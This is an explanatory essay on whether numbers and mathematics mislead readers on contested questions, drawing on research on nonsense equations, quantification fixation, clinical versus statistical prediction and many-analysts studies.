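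Defenders of the calculation answer that the averaging is correct but the inputs are wrong. Assigning a 1% chance that the risk is above 1 in 10 is a bold claim about simulations, and the cosmologist made it only because he wanted his guesses to look evenly spread. That seems right, but it doesn't help him find better inputs. If he has no evidence, it may be better to say so than to publish the average.

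Someone judging an ordinary statistical claim is usually in a better position, because she can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest values she finds believable. With the strong data above, the ratio is 95 if nobody tunes and 20 if everybody does, so if she starts at even odds, she ends up between 95% and 99% confident in the claim. With the weak data, she could end up anywhere from 50% to 89% confident. Similarly, when Costa varied his assumptions about confounders, his conclusions about large effects hardly changed, while those about small effects changed a good deal. Uncertainty about the inputs is therefore a poor reason to doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, but a much better reason to hesitate over a 20% difference in murder rates.

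## Whether numbers persuade people beyond what they show

The case for distrusting mathematical arguments depends on the claim that mathematics persuades people more than it should. Koblitz thought that equations intimidate people who can't follow them, and the judges in the Collins case doubted that jurors could resist a figure like 1 in 12 million. If they were wrong, adding needless mathematics to a claim would be harmless, because it wouldn't make listeners believe the claim any more strongly.

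The claim that numbers persuade people beyond what they show is hard to test because numbers usually carry information. If someone becomes more confident that a drug works after learning that it cut the rate of an illness from 87% to 47%, they have responded sensibly to evidence. To show that mathematical form persuades by itself, an experimenter has to add uninformative mathematics or give two groups the same information in different forms.

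### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) on 200 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and nearly all had read at least ten research reports.

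Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects Black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the equation's symbols could stand for.

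He then subtracted each person's rating of the untouched abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. Half the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half in the other, so any difference in quality between the papers should roughly cancel out.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage from the equation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields together | 200 | 4.7 | 21.0 |
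| Other fields, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 23.3 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 21.2 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 |

An average advantage of 4.7 points is small compared with how much the differences varied from person to person (a standard deviation of 21). If those differences followed a bell curve, about 59% of readers would prefer the abstract with the equation, compared with 50% if the equation made no difference. With 200 people, the true average could plausibly be from about 2 to 8 points.

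The figures for the separate fields are less certain still. For the 31 people with "other" degrees, the plausible range runs from about 5 to 22 points. Eriksson lists medicine among the fields in which he found no effect, but 16 people are too few to tell, since their true average could be anywhere from −5 to 11. The contrast between the scientists and the people from the humanities and social sciences is better supported. Experience of reading research didn't seem to help, since the equation impressed people who had read more than 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics may have protected the scientists, but Eriksson points out that he didn't test this, and people who choose such degrees may differ in other ways.

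It is also unclear whether the mathematics itself impressed anyone, because Eriksson didn't test the effect of adding a meaningless sentence in words. A reader who couldn't follow the equation might have thought the researchers had built a model as well as collected data, and given them credit for the extra work. Eriksson suggests that people may be impressed by whatever they don't understand. He cites an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts, but not to neuroscientists. If he is right, a listener who is wary of equations should be just as wary of jargon.

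### Charts and formulas for imaginary drugs

A better-known experiment seemed to show a much larger effect. In *Blinded with Science* (2014), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University gave 61 people a description of a drug that was supposed to prevent colds, and showed half of them a bar graph too. The graph only repeated two numbers from the text: 87% of the untreated group fell ill, compared with 47% of those who took the drug. Yet 97% of the people who saw the graph believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of the others, according to a press column quoted in Legally Sociable's *Adding a chart to scientific findings makes it more persuasive* (2014).

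With about 30 people in each group, a gap of 29 percentage points comes to only about nine people. Tal and Wansink ran two more experiments of similar size. In one, with 56 people, they tested whether the graph had worked simply by repeating the numbers, so they repeated the numbers in the text for those who saw no graph. The graph still raised ratings of the drug, although both groups remembered the figures equally well. In the other, 57 people read about a drug for inflammation. Those who also saw its chemical formula expected it to work for 5.9 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for the rest, as FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014) reported.

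Tal and Wansink concluded that people associate graphs and formulas with science and trust a claim more when it comes with them. According to The Journalist's Resource, they also found that the effect was stronger among participants who believed more strongly in science. This suggests that respect for science may not protect people from claims that only look scientific.

By March 2018, Wansink had eight retractions, two of them of the same paper, and 15 corrections, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Rotten Research* (2018). That September, Cornell announced that he had resigned and that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and using "problematic statistical techniques", the Associated Press reported. Wansink admitted mistakes but denied fraud.

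*Blinded with Science* was not among the papers retracted by early 2018. Tal told Discover that he had designed, run and analyzed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalyzed one of its datasets and got the same results (*Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*, 2018). The reanalysis is some protection against calculation errors, but it can't show whether 61 other people would have answered the same way.

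In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) ran four replications of an earlier finding that adding a chart to a text about a drug made the text more persuasive. Across 623 people on two online platforms, the text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. They also tested whether the original result arose because a chart helps people see how well the drug works, which would give them good reason to believe in it more. They found some sign of this, but the gain in understanding was probably very small. They allow that the original effect may appear only under particular conditions.

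Someone who dismissed the study because of Wansink's record would have reached the right degree of doubt, but through reasoning that could easily have misled them. His record made misuse more likely, but Tal had a reasonable answer to it. The replications are a much better reason for doubt because they involved ten times as many people as the original graph experiment and would count against the finding whatever Wansink's record.

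Similarly, an often-cited study reported that people found scientific claims more credible when a picture of a brain came with them. When other psychologists repeated it with 197 people, they found no hint of the effect, according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*. Eriksson's experiment was about the same size as that replication, and he ran it alone, so his average of 4.7 points may also prove too high.

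### When only one consideration has a number

Even accurate numbers can mislead in another way. Koblitz and the historian Thomas Haskell complained that people neglect what they can't measure in favor of what they can. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) call this effect "quantification fixation", and the strongest evidence for it comes from the 21 preregistered experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, that they report in *Does counting change what counts?*

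In a typical experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe had five stars and cost $400 a night, while Hotel Milton had three stars and cost $100. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

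The same thing happened with other choices and other substitutes for numbers, including letter grades, words and bars:

| Option | Chosen when its stronger point had the number | Chosen when its weaker point had the number |
|---|---|---|
| Better-rated, more expensive hotel | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Better-connected, less sustainable conference site | 78.0% | 60.8% |
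| Employee likelier to advance but likelier to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker with the better score in a math game | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the better finance score (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity with the better finance score (national sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Across these rows, participants chose the option that was better on the point shown as a number between 56% and 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without the effect. The choice of charity involved a real donation, and participants who hired a worker earned money if their worker did well at a trivia game. The math score predicted trivia performance better than the other score did, and participants earned 6% less when the math score was shown as a bar and the other score as a number.

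Ambiguity in the words or pictures doesn't explain the results. In the experiment with the two employees, Chang and colleagues told participants exactly what each phrase meant, such as 95% for "almost certain." Among participants who saw everything in numbers, 27.9% chose the employee more likely to advance, compared with 32.7% of those who saw everything in words, a difference that chance could explain. So numbers distorted the choice only when one consideration had a number and the other did not.

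Their explanation is that numbers are easier to compare. Anyone can see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but it takes more effort to judge the difference between "almost certain" and "a very good chance". To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two public works projects, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. With simple scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial project when benefit was the attribute given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. When the same scores were written as 51/68 and 23/92, the difference reversed slightly, with 72.7% choosing that project when benefit was the number and 78.4% when efficiency was. If numbers persuaded people mainly by looking scientific, the awkward fractions should have worked at least as well as the simple ones.

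Precision doesn't seem to be the reason either, since a price range of $25 to $45 had about the same effect as a price of $35. People also didn't think an attribute was more important because it was given as a number.

The pattern of who was more affected is nearly the opposite of Eriksson's. In the national sample of 602 adults, skill on a short mathematics test made no detectable difference, but people who said they were comfortable with numbers were more affected. Each extra point on a six-point scale of comfort widened the gap between the two groups by about ten percentage points. This is compatible with Eriksson's finding. A scientist can recognize that an equation is nonsense, but an accurate hotel price contains no error to notice, and someone who likes working with numbers will find it especially easy to use.

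All 21 experiments came from one team, and most participants were making quick choices for small payments. They were also choosing between options, while someone who hears an argument about the death penalty has to decide what is true. But the experiments are closely relevant to Tribe's worry that a figure for the palm print would lead jurors to neglect the unmeasured chance that the defendant was framed. The effect disappeared when both considerations had numbers, which gives some support to Finkelstein and Fairley, who wanted jurors to calculate. Calculating would help, though, only if someone also put a number on the chance of framing, and there may be no good basis for one.

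Chang and colleagues expected some readers to be surprised, because earlier research had suggested that numbers are dull and that stories often influence people more. The story of one victim can draw more sympathy than statistics about thousands. So a skeptic who distrusts numbers because they persuade too easily should be at least as careful with anecdotes like the chaplain's.

### Percentages and military decisions

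Intelligence agencies have worried for decades that a precise probability will make a guess look like science. A leading textbook warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and in 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser call this the "illusions of rigor" argument in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They reasoned that if the argument were right, officials who received percentages should be more willing to act, or react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or see less need to wait for more information.

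They tested these predictions on 407 national security officials at two military colleges, most of them lieutenant colonels, colonels or naval officers of equivalent rank. The officials read about imaginary operations, such as a hostage rescue. Some read, for example, that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, while others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. The officials then rated their support for the operation and for waiting to learn more on scales from 1 to 7. Another 1,458 people took the same survey online.

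None of the three predictions came true. Among 208 officials who each read three scenarios, percentages lowered average support by 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Online, percentages lowered it by 0.45 points. The other 199 officials read only a hostage rescue with middling odds, and their average support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages. Their wish to wait for more information rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with percentages. In the larger group, support for the same version of the rescue fell by a similar amount, 0.92 points, so the result for that scenario is probably not a fluke. *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016), an earlier version of the study, reports that percentages had no consistent effect on how confident participants felt.

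One possible reason is that people are more apt to think of the 35% chance of failure when they read "a 65% chance of success" than when they read "likely." Another is that readers took the words and the numbers to mean different things. The experiment followed official guidelines that divide the scale into seven equal parts, which makes "unlikely" about 35%. But people asked what "unlikely" means to them typically say about 16%, according to a review that the earlier version cites. A danger described as "unlikely" would then have sounded less than half as probable as one described as a 35% chance, and officials who read the percentage would have had good reason to be more cautious.

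On either explanation, the results are evidence against the simple view that putting a number on a proposal makes people accept it. They are weaker evidence about the effect of equations or statistical studies, because the officials saw only percentages, which they could understand.

Numbers did have a worrying effect on the people who produced them. When the researchers asked participants for probabilities on questions about foreign affairs, those who answered in percentages gave more extreme answers and were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases. The problem was concentrated among the people who were worst at the task. Numbers can still improve forecasts. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) found that converting 888,328 numerical forecasts into vaguer categories made them less accurate. Training may also reduce the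 overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved how well national security officials judged uncertainty. But a listener who hears "95%" from an untrained speaker has reason to suspect that "very likely" would have been more accurate.

### Whether a reader who can check should discount

Treating Eriksson's rating points as percentage points of belief lets us compare awe of mathematics with other reasons for discounting. This assumption favors the skeptics, because his participants rated the quality of research and might not have changed their minds about its conclusions at all. A reader who ought to be 50% sure of a claim would then be 54.7% sure after seeing a meaningless equation, which amounts to treating the equation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 54.7/45.3, or about 1.2. The ratio would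 be 1.3 for participants with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, and 1.8 for those with "other" degrees.

These errors are small compared with the effect of tuning. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance that an analyst had tuned the analysis cut a likelihood ratio from 8 to 3. Correcting for an excess by a factor of 1.2 would cut it only to 6.7.

Awe is also the reader's reaction and not part of the claim. A reader who has worked out that a study deserves a ratio of 8 has added nothing out of awe, so cutting the ratio to 6.7 would make her less accurate. The scientists in Eriksson's experiment gave no extra credit for the equation on average, so they had nothing to correct. Readers who can follow and check the mathematics have no reason to discount it just because it impresses other people.

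Readers who can't check the mathematics have a better reason to be careful, though awe of it would by itself justify only a small discount. If equations impress people even slightly, someone with a strong case has as much motive to add one as someone with a weak case. An advertiser gains as much from a formula on the label whether or not the drug works, so the formula is hardly evidence either way. It should prompt readers to ask, as Alexander recommended, what the mathematics would prove if it were correct.

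For people who can check statistics, quantification fixation (giving numbers more weight than words) is a greater danger than false figures, because checking doesn't remove it. Suppose a legislator reads that murder is 20% less common in states with the death penalty and that wrongful executions are "rare". He might spend a week confirming the 20% and still give too little weight to the word "rare". Discounting the 20% would be a poor remedy, since it may be exactly right. He would do better to ask how rare wrongful executions are. If nobody can tell him, he could put the difference in murder rates into words too and see whether his decision changes.

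## Whether judgment without numbers does better

A listener who discounts a statistic has to rely more on something else. Suppose he gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, because it sounds wrong to him. A study with a likelihood ratio of 8 should raise that to 67%. If he suspects the analysis was tuned to get its result and cuts the ratio to 3, he reaches only 43%. The discount protects him if the study is bad, but it also leaves him closer to his first impression, which may have come from a vivid story or from his friends. Distrusting numbers makes people more accurate only if what they rely on instead is less prone to error.

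Psychologists have studied a version of this question since the 1920s, mostly by asking whether experts or simple formulas make better predictions about people.

### Meehl's comparison

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines them, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. The rule can even use an interviewer's impression of a patient, if somebody records it as a rating.

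*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) describes a comparison from Illinois in 1928, the earliest that Grove and Meehl knew of. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 men on parole, such as their age and offense, and counted how many were favorable. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of 68 men with at least 16 favorable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists predicted successful paroles about as well as the count did, but Grove and Meehl say they were much worse at predicting failures. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

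Meehl found about 20 such studies. He counted one as a win for the experts, but Grove and Meehl say its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review, covers 136 studies of health and human behavior comparing predictions by experts and by formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The reviewers counted a win only if the gap was at least as large as the gap between being right 60% of the time and 50% of the time. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In other analyses of the same studies, formulas won between 33% and 47% of them and experts between 6% and 16%.

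In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, often including an interview. Training and experience made little difference. The experts' eight wins had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field where intuition is reliably better. But the reviewers left out some comparisons in which experts could decline to predict, and knowing when to decline may be part of good judgment. Nearly half of the results were also ties. Grove and Meehl would count a tie in the formula's favor because formulas are cheaper, but cost doesn't matter to a listener who only wants to know what to believe.

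More recent evidence from medicine is less favorable to formulas. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models at predicting what would happen to patients. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, the typical model gave the first a higher risk 73% of the time and the typical doctor 71% of the time. Of 124 comparisons, 25% favored the models, 28% favored the doctors and the rest showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks were closer to how often the outcomes happened, but only four studies compared this. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias, so the near tie is uncertain. *AI matches dermatologists in detecting melanoma, but questions remain about real-world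 use* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which computers and dermatologists were about equally good at detecting melanoma.

Formulas don't always beat experts, but experts seldom outperform them by much. A person who rejects a formula in favor of a hunch also usually has far less training than the experts who were tested against formulas.

### Why averages favor formulas

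Recht thinks formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose 100 prisoners have records that look identical, and 30 of them will commit another crime. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, with 1 for a new crime and 0 for none, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives every prisoner a 30% chance has an average score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A psychiatrist who instead gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, based on impressions unrelated to who will reoffend, has an average score of 0.25. She can beat 0.21 only if her impressions pick out real differences between the prisoners.

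Sometimes an expert knows that a case really does differ from the ones behind the statistics. Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knew about the leg would ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted this, but he wanted a record of how often experts are right when they say that a case is exceptional. The experts in Grove's review usually had extra information but were still rarely more accurate than the statistical methods, which suggests that they made too many exceptions.

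One likely reason, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, is that judges often give too much weight to a case's most striking features. The review also reports that volunteers in laboratory studies predicted considerably worse without immediate feedback on whether they had been correct. People who argue about the death penalty never get such feedback.

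A more basic objection is that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, wrote that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes lie in his own life. In 1952 Bradford Hill, whose smoking study Fisher attacked, answered a similar complaint from doctors by asking how a doctor could learn anything from earlier patients if each patient is unique. Allport's objection is too strong, because it would rule out learning from experience as well as from statistics.

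### Equal weights and random weights

The formulas don't even have to be good ones. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit known outcomes. In an improper one, the researcher chooses the weights some other way, such as making them all equal or even picking them at random, as long as each has the right sign, so that good grades count in an applicant's favor.

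One of Dawes's examples compares two applicants to graduate school. The first has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the second has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would let the 70-point difference on the test swamp any difference in grades, so the two measures first need a common scale. If the average applicant has a score of 650 and grades of 3.5, and the standard deviations are 75 and 0.25, the first applicant is 1.33 standard deviations above average on the test and 0.8 below on grades, for a total of 0.53. The second is 0.4 above on the test and 0.8 above on grades, for a total of 1.2, and so ranks higher. The first would rank higher only if the test counted for more than 1.7 times as much as grades.

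Dawes reported how well such formulas did in five studies. The figures are correlations between the predictions and the outcomes, and the last column shows how well the best-fitting weights predicted new cases.

| What they predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
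| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

Equal weights beat the judges in all five studies, and random weights beat them in four and tied in the other. These results are averages, but only 5 of the 29 clinicians who diagnosed psychosis individually did better than equal weights, and none of the Illinois judges of student grades did. The .19 figure for the professors' ratings is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only 23 students.

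Equal weights also beat the best-fitting weights in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. When there are too few cases, fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes recommended at least 15 or 20 cases for each variable. The studies of grades had 90 students and ten variables. Fitted weights were clearly better in the fourth study, which covered psychosis and had 861 patients and 11 variables.

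Random weights do so well partly because the exact weights matter less than one would expect. If two facts are unrelated to each other, a formula that counts the first twice as much as the second has a correlation of .80 with one that does the reverse. Dawes thought experts were good at choosing which facts to look at and knowing whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. A formula that imitates a judge applies the judge's general policy without his inconsistency.

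Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this explanation on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership, and then combined the ratings into an overall score. Yu and Kuncel kept the seven ratings but combined them with random weights. When they used the same random weights for every candidate, the resulting scores reliably predicted job performance better than the psychologists' overall scores. When they drew new random weights for each candidate, the predictions were about as accurate as the psychologists' in two of the three samples. The psychologists' judgment was still useful because it supplied the seven ratings, but a formula could have combined those ratings at least as well.

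Dawes also tried to predict how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex at least as often as they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. Harford (2026) warns in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that researchers should ask about happiness before the counting starts, because one woman decided to divorce after seeing her totals. But a formula this simple has an advantage on contested topics because it has no weights to adjust, so someone who wanted a particular answer could get it only by choosing different facts to count.

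### What rounding does to forecasts

Some people who distrust precise figures would rather hear that something is "likely" than that it has a 70% chance. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are this vague, using data from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 volunteers in their data gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

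The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider range and scored it again by its squared error. To imitate "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, for example, they divided the scale into three and changed every forecast above 67% to 83%. The table shows how much the average error grew.

| Categories | All forecasters | Best 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases, as officially defined in 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
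| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two ranges, as when analysts write only "we judge" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because their forecasts were the most accurate to begin with. If one of them gives a 98% chance to an event that then happens, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding 98% to 75% raises it to 0.0625, more than 150 times as large but still small. A few questions like this pull up the average increase in error. On the median question, rounding to two ranges increased the best forecasters' error by 142%.

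For most people, then, seven carefully defined phrases are nearly as good as percentages. But the calculation assumes that the listener knows which range each phrase stands for. When the listener doesn't, words can lose much more information than they did in the study. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs put its chance of success at about 30% and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were good.

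The results also partly support the skeptics. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, rounding those probabilities to seven equal ranges slightly improved accuracy on the median question, probably because many of them had been too sure. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about "false precision" can be real, but that vague categories discard what the most accurate forecasters believe.

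All the volunteers gave numbers, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done if they had thought in words from the start. They also had reason to be accurate, because the tournament scored them. An advocate who announces a 70% chance may care more about how it sounds than whether it is accurate, and the study gives listeners no reason to trust his number as much as a forecaster's.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

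The formulas that beat experts often predict badly themselves. Dawes pointed out that a formula's predictions of success in graduate school correlated .4 with professors' ratings, while the admissions committee's predictions correlated .2. A dean replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation was better than explaining 4%. He doubted that anyone could predict much of the rest, since careers also depend on things like whom people marry and whether their research group falls apart.

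Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of doubt in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, mostly from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, the teams also saw six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

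The organizers scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions / squared errors from guessing the average for everyone).

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one an earlier measure of the outcome, did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others.

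No caseworkers or teachers competed, so the challenge does not show that human judgment would have done better. It does give people a good reason to be skeptical of complex models, because thousands of extra variables and advanced methods added little to what a social scientist could predict from four well-chosen facts. Anyone who claims to know what will become of a particular child, whether from a computer model or from long experience, is probably overconfident.

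But statistics can identify a real cause even when R² is low. If half of all people smoked, and 9% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers got lung cancer, smoking would multiply the risk by nine. Yet a model that predicted lung cancer from smoking alone would have an R² of about 0.03, because most smokers would never get the disease. Researchers had published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data, and Salganik and colleagues say that social scientists need to reconcile the understanding they claim with such poor predictions. The smoking example suggests one way to do so, since a claim about averages can be true and important even if it is little help in predicting what will happen to any one family.

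### Which contested questions this evidence reaches

The evidence applies most directly to disputes over many similar predictions whose outcomes can be checked, such as those used in parole, university admissions and hiring. In these cases, decades of results count against replacing a tested formula with intuition. There may still be good objections to a particular formula. Recht notes that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that medical risk scores can remain in use for decades after they stop working well. People can also reasonably object to a parole formula for reasons other than accuracy, for example because prisoners can't argue with it.

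Whether the death penalty deters murder can't be checked the way a prediction can, because nobody can observe how many murders a state would have had under the opposite policy. Nobody can therefore measure whether experts or formulas answer the question better. The weaknesses that Dawes found in human judgment probably remain, and the lack of feedback may make them worse. But formulas lose much of their advantage too, because researchers can't test them against known answers. The formulas in Meehl's studies were also tested against outcomes that their makers didn't control, while an advocate can tune an analysis of murder rates without any later result exposing him. The research on prediction is therefore a reason to distrust one's hunches about deterrence, but not a reason to accept an advocate's statistics without checking them.

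Statistics are even less able to settle questions about values. In *Using numbers to replace judgment*, Gelman discusses a complaint by Julian Marewski and Lutz Bornmann that committees use citation counts to avoid judging the quality of research. He agrees that judgment is unavoidable and that adding seemingly objective numbers to it can do harm. Meehl's results don't contradict this, because although a formula may predict citations better than any professor, somebody still has to decide whether citations are what a university should want.

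Numbers can still help people argue about values, as Dawes showed with a dispute from 1974. The Denver police wanted to adopt hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the bullets caused worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to defend its choice. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the experts only to rate the bullets on each goal: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree which goal mattered most, so the researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the one the police were using and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council and the other parties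 accepted it. The ratings revealed an option both sides had overlooked, but the equal weights were a compromise that no ballistics test could have shown to be correct.

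## How much results on contested topics depend on the analyst

An advocate can adjust an analysis of murder rates to get the result they want, but honest analysts also have to choose states, years and methods, and they may get different results from the same records. If competent analysts often reach opposite results from one dataset, a single published number deserves less weight than its stated precision suggests, even if the analyst was honest. How much less depends on how widely analysts' results vary, which researchers have begun to measure.

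### Counting the choices

Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible choices in an analysis that can change its result. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether states with the death penalty have fewer murders because of it. She has to make at least these choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the sample | Start in 1977, 1985 or 1995 | 3 |
| States in the sample | All states, or only those bordering a state with the opposite law | 2 |
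| Outcome | All murders, or only those that could bring a death sentence | 2 |
| Controls | Adjust or don't adjust for each of five things: unemployment, police numbers, prison population, young men and city dwellers | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Model | Compare states with each other, compare each state with its own past, or do the latter and allow for national trends | 3 |

These options, none of which is unreasonable, allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 32 × 3 = 1,152 analyses, and one more optional control would double the number.

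Researchers usually call a finding statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5% of the time. If the death penalty had no effect and the analyst ran 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Her analyses use the same records, so they aren't independent, and 20 of them would give a lower chance, but she has 1,152 to choose from. If she runs only one, neither she nor her readers will know what the others would have found.

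### Red cards in soccer

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Between them, the teams adjusted for 14 optional variables, such as a player's position or height. Each variable can be included or left out, which allows 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations before anyone chooses a model. The 29 teams used 21 combinations.

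Each team's result can be written as an odds ratio, which here is the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Because red cards are rare, 1.31 means the darkest-skinned players got them about 31% more often. Twenty teams (69%) found a significant effect in this direction, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

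The full range of estimates makes the teams' disagreement look worse than it was. The team with the highest estimate, 2.93, gave a plausible range of 0.11 to 78.66, which is so wide that the team had learned almost nothing about the size of the effect. Nineteen of the 29 estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.5. Someone who read only one team's report would probably have got a fair idea of the effect's size, but would have had a nearly one in three chance of reading that the effect was not statistically significant.

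Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their ratings of each other's methods readily explained the differences. Adjusting for a player's club and league, as ten teams did, may have mattered. The data listed a player's club and league at the time the records were compiled but counted red cards from his whole career, so analysts argued about whether the adjustment was defensible.

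The question was also ambiguous. It could mean whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, which requires adjusting only for the number of games. It could also mean whether referees are biased, which requires comparing players in similar positions, because some positions involve more tackling. Two teams that answer these different questions can get different results without contradicting each other. If analysts first agree on one precise question, even hundreds of different models of the red-card data give a much narrower range of answers.

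### Immigration and support for social policy

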